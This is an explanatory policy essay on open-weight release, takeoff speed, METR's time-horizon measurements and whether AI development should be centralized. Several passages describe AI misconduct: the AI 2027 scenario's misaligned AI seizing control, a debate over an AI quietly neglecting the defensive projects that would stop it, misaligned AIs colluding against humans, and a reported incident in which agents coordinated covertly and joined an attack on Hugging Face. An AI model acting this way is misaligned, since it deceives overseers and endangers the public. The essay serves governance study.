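The table uses invented numbers, with costs in billions of dollars. Only the chance of entrenchment differs between the columns.

| | Entrenchment unlikely | Entrenchment more likely |
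|---|---|---|
| Chance of irreversible harm from release (q) | 2% | 2% |
| Cost of that harm (D) | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| **Expected harm from release (qD)** | **100** | **100** |
| Benefit forgone by waiting (b) | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of entrenchment (r) | 0.1% | 1% |
| Cost of entrenchment (E) | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| **Expected cost of holding back (b + rE)** | **30** | **210** |
| Better choice | Hold back | Release |

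Two people who agree completely about how dangerous this model is could still reach opposite conclusions, because the answer changes when r, the chance of entrenchment, passes 0.45%, and nobody can estimate r precisely enough to say whether it is above or below that. The value of r also depends on how the developer holds back. One company keeping a model private for six months while several rivals sell something similar adds very little to the risk of entrenchment, but handing every frontier model to one permanent authority could add a lot.

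The inequality leaves out other developers, who may publish an equivalent model anyway. If a rival's release had the same harms, public benefits and protection from entrenchment, withholding would prevent less harm but also lose less of the benefits and protection. Both sides of the inequality would shrink in proportion, so the decision would matter less but the better choice would stay the same. The balance shifts when withholding delays some people more than others, for example if criminals download a foreign model that law-abiding companies may not use. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) formally models this uneven spread.

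### Would anyone open a closed model later?

The usual argument for caution is that a developer can open a closed model later but can't close an open one. This is a good reason to wait when the benefit of immediate release is small. But everyone else benefits from waiting only if the people who control the model eventually decide to open it, and they may have strong reasons not to.

In the two-period model, the developer always publishes a safe model eventually. Suppose instead that there is only a 50% chance of this, and that a safe open model would be worth $200 billion to the public in the second period. With a 98% chance that the model is safe, the expected loss from the developer's refusal is 0.98 × 0.5 × 200, or $98 billion. In the column where entrenchment is unlikely, this raises the cost of holding back from $30 billion to $128 billion, which makes release the better choice even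 though the risk of entrenchment hasn't changed.

OpenAI's record supports both sides. In 2019 it withheld the full version of GPT-2, released smaller versions first, and then published the whole model, as the argument for waiting assumes developers will do. But *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* describes how OpenAI and much of the industry kept their weights closed from GPT-3 onward. When OpenAI next published a language model's weights, in August 2025, it released two new models instead of opening GPT-3 or GPT-4.

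Competition may make a holder more willing to release a model. By August 2025, Chinese developers had become important suppliers of open-weight models, and OpenAI may have decided that staying out of that market would hurt it more than joining. If so, the option to release later is worth more to the public while the holder has rivals. A holder close to entrenchment would not face this pressure, though outsiders would most need it to release something then.

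A company gives up little by publishing a model that its newer products have already replaced. Researchers and small businesses may still find the old model useful, but it won't do much to restrain a company that is two generations ahead. A promise to release a model openly later is more valuable if it includes a date and someone other than the developer can enforce it.

### Alexander's case for waiting for a warning

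In an August 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that people who worry about AI shouldn't spend their effort trying to ban open weights now. He reasons that the public hates to prepare for a disaster but is eager to react, or overreact, once a small one has happened, and cites September 11, Covid and the Hugging Face incident. On this view, campaigners should demand action in advance only where the first warning would come too late.

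A takeover by superintelligent AI would be such a case. A system planning to seize power would try to avoid alarming anyone until it was ready, so there might be no small takeover to learn from. The research needed to prevent a takeover could also take years.

Alexander thinks misuse is different because its early forms would cause noticeable but survivable damage. If criminals use open models for hacking, they may do billions of dollars of damage, and governments will then ban the models long before the internet collapses. Biological attacks are scarier, but most past attempts by non-state groups killed nobody, and AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. He expects that an AI-assisted anthrax mailing that killed two people would be enough to make the government panic.

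Alexander raises the strongest objection to his own argument. Biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there may be no attempts between the time AI makes them twice as effective and the time it makes them a thousand times as effective, about nine doublings later. The table shows the chance of no warning attack in that period, if attempts happen at random and at a steady average rate.

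| Time for each doubling | Length of the interval | One attempt every five years | Four attempts every five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 9 years | 17% | Under 0.1% |
| Four months | 3 years | 55% | 9% |

He answers that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, which would move the world from the third column toward the fourth. Even if it didn't, he expects hacking alone to get people's attention. The first claim is plausible but untested. The second assumes that voters and officials would treat a wave of cyberattacks as a reason to restrict models that can help with biology, when they might simply pay for better cybersecurity. An attack also works as a warning about AI only if investigators can tell that AI made a difference, and nobody established that in the firewall attacks that followed the PHP flaws.

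A ban imposed after the warning couldn't recall models already in circulation. Alexander's plan therefore works only if those models are still fairly weak when the warning comes and the ban stops the much more dangerous ones that would have come next. The ban would also have to stop foreign developers from publishing their models. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) asks whether governments could implement a ban on open-weight models at all.

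Alexander doesn't apply his test to abuse of power by a few, where it would give mixed results. People planning a sudden coup have the same reason to hide their plans as a hostile AI does. Elected leaders who dismantle democracy usually do it gradually and in public, which gives plenty of warning. But V-Dem found that once a democracy begins to decline, it breaks down about 80% of the time. Opponents can't count on the quick reaction Alexander expects after a terrorist attack, partly because the leader they need to stop already runs the government.

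### Whether emergency restrictions end

If governments react to a small disaster with sweeping controls on AI, waiting for the disaster could increase the risk that control becomes entrenched. Caplan similarly worried that exaggerated fears of catastrophe would be used to justify a world government. He accepted that a small chance of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity were otherwise doomed, but thought history showed that "moderation and inaction are underrated."

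Governments lift some emergency measures and keep others. Britain introduced identity cards at the start of the Second World War and abolished them in 1952. China kept its "zero covid" controls for nearly three years, then dropped most of them in December 2022, after nationwide protests and growing economic strain. But Anastasopoulos and Lian note that the authorities detained or pressured some of the protesters even as they relaxed the health rules. The American national emergency declared three days after the September 11 attacks was still in force in 2025, because presidents had renewed it every year.

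These few cases suggest that restrictions are more likely to end when they burden many people every day. Powers that most people never notice can last for decades, and a later government may use them for its own purposes.

The first American restrictions on frontier models fit this pattern. The export controls that took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market ended after several weeks, but the government could impose them again. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI* (2026) warned that until Congress acts, developers' main products "can be suspended with little warning." By October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI...* (Conner, 2026) was describing the administration's AI framework as licensing in all but name. The administration still hadn't published the text, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it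 covered.

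## If AI advances very fast, can rivals and outsiders still check its developers?

Legislators, judges, voters and competitors need time to respond when somebody misuses powerful AI, and the faster AI improves, the more its developer can do before they respond. At the pace of 2026, a company six months behind the leader can still compete with it. If AI systems took over most AI research, a six-month gap might be too large to close in anything that depends on software alone. Factories, robots and air filters would still take time to build, and people disagree about how much protection that delay would give.

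### How AI could speed up its own development

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A slow takeoff might last decades, and a fast one a few months.

The usual argument for a fast takeoff involves a feedback loop. AI companies improve their models partly by finding better algorithms and training methods. Once AI systems can do that research, each improvement gives the company more capable AI researchers, or lets it run more of them on the same chips, so they find the next improvement sooner.

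Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the loop speeds up only if the first effect is stronger. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) capture this with r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research to date doubles. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when it is below 1. In a simple version of the model, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Here is what that implies if the first doubling takes 30 days.

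| r | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 435 days | 1,600 days |
| 1 | 30 days | 300 days |
| 1.2 | 11 days | 190 days |
| 2 | 1.3 days | 100 days |

Software can't improve forever, so in Davidson and Houlden's full model r falls as efficiency approaches its limits. They guessed that r would start between 0.4 and 3.6, and that full automation would immediately make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast. That initial speedup could produce a burst of progress even if r were below 1. They put the chance of more than three years' worth of AI progress in under a year at about 60%, and of more than ten years' worth at about 20%.

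The paper calls its estimate of the limits especially speculative. In a discussion of the paper, Davidson accepted that the range should be much wider, which would make a very large explosion more likely than the paper calculated.

One objection is that automated AI researchers would still need computing power. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, consider two forms of this problem. Training a new system from scratch takes months, and testing a new algorithm often requires experiments that use a lot of computing power. A million automated researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting to use them. Eth and Davidson think workarounds could still allow a runaway loop. For example, a lab might improve an existing model instead of training a new one, or test its ideas on small models. But results from small models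 don't always hold for large ones, so it's hard to know how much time this would save.

Another objection is that speeding up one part of research leaves the other parts as bottlenecks. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, argues that this limits the gains from faster coding, though he notes that others at METR disagree with his model. If researchers spend half their time coding and AI makes coding instantaneous, they can finish at most twice as many projects. But that limit rises as AI automates more of the work. It would be tenfold at 90% automation, and full automation would remove it.

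Physical production is slower still. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three feedback loops. AI improves only software in the first, also improves chip technology in the second, and also expands chip production in the third, which they call "full-stack". They expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one country or company, because it could happen inside a single developer's data centers. A full-stack explosion would involve many industries and countries, so more people would have some control over it. For people who worry about concentrated power, the type of explosion may therefore matter as much as its speed.

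### Evidence from inside one company

AI already seems to be speeding up AI research, though far less than full automation might. METR investigated Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026, using internal data and about 15 interviews with employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with 80% of the acceleration (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop a further increase over the next year.

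The estimate is quite uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks. It drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. The tasks also mostly have clear answers, while much of research is deciding what to try. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which AI models designed new evaluations for METR, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. If judging what is worth trying stays hard to automate, the need for people will limit the pace of research for longer than the coding results suggest.

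Outsiders have trouble settling the question because Anthropic holds most of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable if racing is dangerous, but the redactions mean the public must trust METR's account of evidence the public can't see.

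Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, credits Anthropic with allowing the investigation and supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the company. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, is another name for the feedback loop.) A subpoena could give legislators the evidence without giving it to Anthropic's competitors, if the legislators kept it secret. Mowshowitz also points out that the acceleration is much harder to see from public models alone. A rival or regulator who studied only those models could easily underestimate the leader's pace.

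### What a six-month lead is worth

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon. METR gives AI systems a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each task takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do everything a person can do in two hours, or that it can work alone for that long. METR's human testers also don't know the project beforehand, so they resemble new hires more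 than experienced staff.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a developer with a six-month lead is about 1.7 doublings ahead, so its best model can do tasks roughly three times as long as its rival's can. The next table keeps the lead at six months and changes only the pace of progress.

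| Pace of progress | Time per doubling | Doublings in six months | Ratio of task lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in late 2026 | 3.6 months | 1.7 | 3 |
| Three times faster | 1.2 months | 5 | 32 |
| Ten times faster | 11 days | 17 | About 100,000 |

Task length does not measure power, so a model that can do tasks 100,000 times as long isn't 100,000 times as good at winning wars or elections. The best public models had reached a horizon of about 27 hours by November, and a task 100,000 times as long would take one person well over a thousand years. Nobody could test that, and it's not clear the number would mean anything. The calculation shows only that a modest lead at one pace of progress can become enormous at another.

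Even at ordinary task lengths, a tenfold increase in length doesn't always add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks.

The doubling time seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

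The bigger doubt is whether METR's trend describes ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of the trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If these findings hold, a six-month lead may be worth less in messy real work than in METR's tests.

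If a rival automates its own research six months after the leader does, it will go through the same acceleration and eventually reach the same limits. The gap in ability would be temporary, but it might be very large for a few months, and the leader could use those months to make its position permanent. The lead could also grow if the leader stopped selling access to its best models and used them only for its own research, because competitors could no longer train their own models on the outputs.

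### How long checks take

Governments usually act much more slowly than AI developers. The European Union's AI Act took 39 months from proposal to entry into force. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and in August 2024, almost four years later, a judge ruled that the company had broken the law. Here is how many times METR's horizon would double during these and other checks.

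| Check | Time needed | Doublings at the late-2026 pace | Doublings at three times that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR measures a new model's time horizon | 2 weeks | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| A rival six months behind catches up to the leader's present level | 6 months | 1.7 | 5 |
| Voters elect a new US House of Representatives | 2 years | 7 | 20 |
| The EU passes a law like the AI Act | 39 months | 11 | 33 |
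| A US court decides a large antitrust case | 46 months | 13 | 38 |

The largest numbers aren't forecasts, because progress might not stay three times faster for four years. But even without a takeoff, the legal process is slow compared with AI development. Competitors and outside testers are the only checks in the table that act within a doubling or two.

Outside testing can also take much longer than the two-week minimum METR gives. In a separate report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its models as of July 15 posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR published the review on November 5, almost four months after that date, or about one doubling at the current pace. If progress had been ten times faster, about ten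 doublings would have passed before the review was published.

Officials can sometimes act quickly. A judge can issue a temporary order within days, and the US government took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market in 2026 without passing a new law. Governments can also write rules in advance that take effect automatically once a model reaches a certain ability. But the quickest discretionary powers mostly belong to presidents, ministers and security agencies. A fast takeoff would therefore leave more of the decisions to them, which would worry people whose main fear is that a head of state will use AI to seize power.

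### The argument over AI 2027

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published a scenario called *AI 2027* with Scott Alexander and others. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its research while racing a Chinese rival, DeepCent. In one ending, OpenBrain wrongly believes that its AI is aligned. A misaligned AI named Consensus-1 takes control of the world, secretly infects almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030, and then triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones kill the survivors. In the other ending, people survive because the United States slows down at a critical moment to make its AI's reasoning understandable.

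Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is the best-known advocate of defensive acceleration, or d/acc. The idea is to speed up technologies that protect people without giving a central authority more control. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) expected slower progress than the scenario describes but accepted its pace for the sake of argument. His main objection was that, in the scenario, the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defenses stay about the same. Medicine has cured cancer and aging by 2029 in the scenario, so he thought people should also have far better protection against a virus.

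Biology was his most detailed example. He guessed that better air filtering and ultraviolet light could cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate detection of infections by a factor of 3, and stronger immune defenses by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut it by a factor of 18. A person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, so this would lower the number to about one or fewer, and outbreaks would stop growing. Constant monitoring for unfamiliar viruses would also make it harder for a biological weapon to spread unnoticed.

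Like Garfinkel and Dafoe, Buterin also expected better bug-finding tools to favor software's defenders in the end, provided everyone had them. To protect people from manipulation by AI, he proposed giving them their own AI, run locally and designed to serve their interests, to check what they see and hear. It could help even if it were somewhat weaker than the manipulator's AI. If a crisis lasted less than one election cycle, it might be enough for politicians, officials and key programmers to have such tools.

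He didn't think these defenses would guarantee a human victory, but a good chance that its attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already had a powerful position to lose. He also set three conditions: local authorities that Consensus-1 doesn't control must run physical security, Consensus-1 must be unable to hack all of their defenses at once, and it must not control information so completely that nobody wants to resist.

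Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, reposted Buterin's essay the next day and answered it in comments. He agreed that a rival company with an aligned superintelligence could prepare countermeasures against any particular attack and deploy them quickly enough, but he doubted that such a rival would exist. He expected that the leading companies would by then have merged with their competitors, bought them or driven them out of business, so the people Buterin relied on to build the defenses would be working with the same misaligned AI that planned the attack.

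He also thought a six-month lead was probably too long for a rival to overcome, because the stronger AI might think of an attack the defenders hadn't considered or sabotage their work. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier throughout the takeoff. At least one of them would still need an aligned AI, and he expected aligning one to set a company back by more than three months.

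Even good defenses might prevent only a sudden defeat. Kokotajlo gave the example of France, which could protect its power grid and computer networks from superintelligent hacking and still lose to robot armies built by the American and Chinese economies.

Tom Davidson, who worked on the takeoff models described above, disagreed with Kokotajlo about the six months. He expected both a large build-out of physical infrastructure and an AI takeover to take years, so defenders six months behind would still have time. He thought Buterin's argument should make people more comfortable with only one lab solving alignment, and that it was a reason to oppose merging everything into a single project.

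His point depends on how fast the physical economy can grow. Suppose two sides build robots at the same rate, but one starts six months earlier. If the number of robots doubles every year, the leader has 1.4 times as many as its rival, which is hardly decisive. If the number doubles every month, the leader has 64 times as many. In the slower case, a huge lead in software might produce only a small lead in soldiers and factories.

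But slow construction could also hurt the defenders, because installing filters and sensors in millions of buildings takes far more labor than releasing a virus. Davidson's reply is therefore stronger against a takeover that requires an industrial buildup than against one that starts with a pathogen or a cyberattack. The AI in the scenario does need a buildup, because without one its attack would kill the people who keep its power plants running.

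Davidson and Kokotajlo also argued about whether a misaligned AI could avoid building good defenses without anyone noticing. Davidson imagined OpenBrain's employees asking both the AI and human experts for the 50 most promising projects. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had left out, this would be some evidence that it was holding back. Kokotajlo replied that the AI could fund many impressive projects and neglect only the ones that would stop it. He said some employees would suspect it but couldn't persuade enough of their colleagues. He compared them to members of the public who want OpenAI to limit its own power but can't agree on what would prove bad faith.

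Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, thought a company whose whole staff supported the test would have much more influence over its AI than a few critics have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo accepted this and said he had been imagining leaders who already trusted the AI. Building the defenses may therefore depend on the people in charge having doubts early enough.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a more practical problem. Some people had become delusional after long conversations with chatbots, and he asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk them out of their delusions. Even when the technology for a defense exists, somebody has to want it, pay for it and persuade people to use it.

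Buterin and Kokotajlo reached different conclusions but agreed on several points. Both thought defenses would have a better chance if AI took longer to arrive. Kokotajlo accepted that hostility to open-source AI becomes riskier if Buterin is right about defense. He also shared Buterin's worry about the common assumption that the only way forward is to build one dominant AI and make sure it is aligned and wins the race. He preferred international coordination, which he compared to the United Nations Security Council. Buterin suggested slowing risky AI with a treaty on the most advanced hardware, but warned that armed forces would try to exempt themselves.

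Events since then have moved somewhat toward Kokotajlo's assumptions. Buterin wrote that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling roughly every seven months, and METR later put the doubling time at about half that. Mowshowitz thinks the acceleration METR found at Anthropic is several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. But the leading companies haven't merged, and open models are still only months behind theirs, so one of Kokotajlo's main reasons for expecting the defenses to fail has not held.

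### Why a fast takeoff supports opposite policies

People who expect a fast takeoff can still disagree about centralization, because a lead gives a developer time to be careful but also time to dominate others. Suppose it takes four months to make a new system safe. A developer six months ahead can do the work and still be first, while one three months ahead will lose its lead if it pauses to do the work. People who mainly fear careless racing therefore want a government to merge the projects, or restrict all but one, before the competition gets that close. But a developer with a six-month lead has six months in which nobody can match its AI, whether or not it spends them on safety. People who mainly fear a seizure of power therefore want several comparable developers in place before the takeoff starts, since it may be impossible to create a competitor afterward.

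Kokotajlo's comments show how hard it is to have both close rivals and time for safety. He wanted rivals within three months of the leader, but he expected safety work to take longer than that. Competition close enough to restrain the leader might leave no developer able to take that time unless they all slowed down together. *Pacing the Frontier* asks governments to prepare roughly that option. A binding agreement could preserve several developers without forcing them to race, but someone would need enough authority to enforce it.

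A fast takeoff also limits how much open weights can spread power. At the pace of late 2026, a model six months behind the frontier can do tasks about a third as long as the leading model can. If progress became ten times faster, a model six months behind would trail by about 17 doublings of task length. Publishing its weights would do little to restrain the leading developer, but the model could still help somebody make a virus. People who want to disperse power before a fast takeoff would do better to keep several frontier developers in business, each with its own chips, and to give outside inspectors access to the models that companies use internally.

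Merging the projects would also have to happen early, so governments would have to decide before they knew how fast the takeoff would be or how the leading developer would behave. In a slow takeoff, they could observe both for several years before deciding, because a six-month lead would remain a small advantage.

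## If AI systems may be misaligned, does that settle the case for central control?

Many supporters of central control consider misalignment their best argument, because fewer developers means fewer chances for somebody to build a misaligned system. The argument is strong if one such system could cause a catastrophe by itself, and much weaker if aligned systems could contain it. But if nobody knows how to align very advanced AI, a single project would probably fail too. Governments that merged AI projects before a fast takeoff would be doing so before anyone knew whether the merged project could control what it built.

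### One bad system or one good one

Having more developers could increase the danger in two ways. Each one that trains a very capable model might make a mistake that the others avoid. Developers also compete, and a company that spends three extra months on safety may lose customers to one that doesn't.

To see how much the number of projects matters by itself, suppose there are five, each with an independent 10% chance of producing a misaligned system. The chance that at least one fails is:

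1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%

The chance that all five fail is:

0.1^5 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

When each project has a 10% chance of failure, going from one project to five makes disaster about four times as likely if one bad system is enough to cause it, but 10,000 times less likely if one good system is enough to prevent it.

Competition might also raise each project's 10% risk of failure. If one bad system is enough to cause a catastrophe, five projects are as safe as one only if each cuts its own risk to about 2.1%. If one good system is enough to prevent a catastrophe, five projects are as safe as one even if each has a 63% chance of failure, so people who believe this can tolerate a lot of careless racing.

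In comments on Buterin's reply to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo suggested an intermediate position, that it might be acceptable for weaker AIs to be misaligned as long as the most powerful ones were not. If only the leading system's alignment matters, the risk is 10% however many projects there are, and extra developers do harm only by pushing the leader to hurry.

Which of these is right probably depends on the kind of attack, because aligned systems would have far less time to respond to a pandemic virus than to a takeover that required years of building robots and factories.

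### When projects fail together

The calculation assumes that the projects fail independently, which is unlikely. Alignment researcher Abram Demski argued in a comment on Kokotajlo's post that even hundreds of leading AI companies would train AI with similar methods and data. He added that text written by one AI can end up in another's training data and make the second AI act like the first.

A simple way to include this is to assume some chance that all five projects succeed or fail together because they rely on the same method. Otherwise they fail independently, as before.

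| Chance that the projects share one fate | At least one is misaligned | All five are misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 41% | 0.001% |
| 10% | 38% | 1% |
| 50% | 25% | 5% |
| 90% | 13% | 9% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

As the projects' outcomes become more correlated, the chance that every project fails and the chance that at least one fails both move toward 10%, but at very different rates. A 10% chance that the projects all succeed or fail together makes it a thousand times as likely that every project fails, but hardly changes the chance that at least one does. So a little correlation greatly weakens the case for having many projects as insurance, and does little to reassure people who fear a single bad system.

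Some good practices could make failures at different labs more correlated. When one lab publishes a safety technique and the others adopt it, each lab's own risk should fall, but a hidden flaw in the technique would affect all of them. Distillation could have a similar effect if the new model picks up the original's bad tendencies along with its skills. Five projects would protect better against a shared failure if they used substantially different training methods, but a company in a race has little reason to try an approach that might be slower.

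### Would misaligned AIs help one another?

Several misaligned systems with different goals might keep one another in check, as rival states sometimes do. Lukas Finnveden doubted this in the discussion under Kokotajlo's post. He thought armed forces might plausibly buy AI from several companies, so that different systems ran different units. But if all those systems were misaligned, he thought, they might cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the gains.

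Tom Davidson asked why misaligned AIs would cooperate with one another rather than with people. A single AI that sided with humans could report all the rest. People could also offer it a deal backed by laws and courts. AIs planning a coup would have only one another's promises, and each would know the others were willing to lie and break the law. Davidson compared them to revolutionaries, who often turn on each other after they win.

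Another commenter imagined a misaligned AI helping people defeat two other AIs in return for 80% of all future resources, which is more than it would get by splitting them three ways. Thane Ruthenis replied that people couldn't enforce this bargain, because a superintelligence could betray them once it no longer needed them, and they couldn't trust any tool it gave them to check its honesty.

Finnveden favored offering deals but didn't think they would reliably prevent a takeover. Even if a credible offer of a large share of future resources would work, he thought there was less than a 50% chance that people would make one. He also expected that once AIs became capable enough, people would be unable to judge which one was telling the truth about the others. Davidson conceded that superintelligent systems would eventually become good at making deals and that humanity might not. But he pointed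 out that a few people could make an offer without everyone's agreement, and that an AI with modest wants might accept a modest offer.

Several separately trained AIs can therefore deter one another from misbehaving, as long as people can check the evidence when one AI reports another. Once the systems are too capable for people to check that evidence, having more misaligned systems offers little protection.

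### Forethought's case against a single project

Forethought considered whether the West should have just one AGI project by examining how a merger would affect racing, security and the concentration of power. It called the work a rough research note and expressed little confidence in its conclusions.

Merging Western AI companies into one project would end the race between them, but Forethought suggested the benefit might be smaller than it seems. Teams inside one project can race each other, and regulation could slow separate companies without a merger. Competition can also encourage safety, because rivals have reasons to scrutinize each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. Some customers will also choose a safer product if they can tell which one is safer.

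Dario Amodei calls this kind of competition a "race to the top", and describes one way it works in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. A quicker example came in September, when Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators. Gold (2026) noted in *An open letter to Dario* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed within hours. OpenAI matched the commitment.

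Amodei says the method works best for the company in the lead, and admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic therefore pushes its rivals to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety. He thinks the safety gains don't justify the faster race, because even the best current practices are badly inadequate. A company that copies all its rival's safety practices may still be unsafe if neither knows how to align a superintelligence.

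Merging US AI projects could ease or intensify the race with China. Pooling American chips might lengthen the US lead, which Forethought reasoned would leave more room to slow down when AI becomes dangerous. But China might merge its own projects in response, or try to hold the United States back, for instance by blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas might also slow a merged project. And if politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they might find it hard to pause even with a comfortable lead.

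Security involves a similar trade-off. A single project would have fewer systems to attack and could use the government's best protection. But it would also be a more attractive target, so attackers might try harder and earlier, and a large enough project would have more people and buildings to guard than several small ones. Forethought judged that a merger was more likely to keep the model weights from less capable thieves than from China, which would have the skill and a stronger motive to steal them.

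Forethought leaned against centralizing mainly because it would concentrate power. It expected the government to become more entangled with a single project than with each of several, partly because several projects would have to share one president's attention. It had seen no plan for checks and balances that would still constrain a central project once the project became very powerful. Its best guess was that centralizing is "probably net bad", but it was more confident that nobody should be very sure centralizing would be good.

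Forethought listed several ways it could be wrong. Perhaps only one project could be secure enough, or regulation might fail to restrain competing companies. China might lack the chips to respond to a merger. The risk of AI takeover might also outweigh the risk of concentrated power. Forethought doubted this but hadn't modeled it. It put the chance of doom from misalignment below 10%, which it acknowledged was lower than many people's estimates.

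Someone who accepts the rest of the analysis but thinks misalignment is much more likely might therefore reach the opposite conclusion. They would still have to believe that a merger reduces the danger. Forethought thought a merger wouldn't help much, because China would speed up.

It also argued that the quality of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. It suggested either a central project whose models other companies could adapt and sell, or several projects that would each need a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable system.

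### The case for no project at all

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit, is far more pessimistic about alignment and also opposes a single national project. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that if companies build superintelligent AI soon, the default outcome is loss of control, probably followed by human extinction. They say the field has little or no understanding of how these systems work and no robust way to steer them.

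They compare four possible futures and rate the risks of each as follows.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An international halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| A US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private companies under light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries threatening to sabotage each other's AI | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

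Barnett and Scher give a national project the same rating as private competition on loss of control. They think it would reduce misuse but increase the risk of war and authoritarian rule. These ratings are judgments rather than measurements, but they show that people who are very worried about misalignment needn't want a single developer.

The five-project calculation gives a similar result. If each project has a 90% chance of failure and one bad system is enough for disaster, merging five projects into one reduces the risk only from over 99.9% to 90%. The merger makes the most difference when each project has about a one-in-three chance of failing, cutting the risk from 87% to 33%. So the case for a single builder is strongest for people who think alignment is difficult but a careful team would probably manage it.

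Barnett and Scher want governments to first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere. It would rely heavily on monitoring and controlling specialized chips. They favor using it to halt such development until researchers can justify confidence in resuming, which could take decades. They argue that even people who doubt the danger of misalignment should want the switch, since it would also help against terrorism and international instability.

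The paper's plan would centralize the rules about as far as possible but let nobody build frontier AI. The paper acknowledges that the plan would be hard to carry out, would delay AI's benefits and is not a complete strategy. Its table gives the plan a medium risk of harmful lock-in, presumably because an authority able to stop AI development worldwide would have a lot of power. The paper also sets out a research agenda of about 400 open questions, many about how the switch would work.

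Amodei rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable. He fears that authoritarian states would get ahead, and he thinks careful developers can make the risks very small. He and MIRI disagree largely over whether the risk, put at 10% in the calculation, depends on how carefully companies work. Amodei compares the view that it doesn't to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Mowshowitz agrees that careless developers can make the risk much worse, and that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, but complains that Amodei asserts without argument that care will be enough for much stronger ones.

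### What went wrong in 2026

Until 2026, most of this debate concerned hypothetical systems. That summer's incidents provided better evidence, beginning with the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of AI agents to work separately on a difficult cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). About 1,200 of them found ways to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

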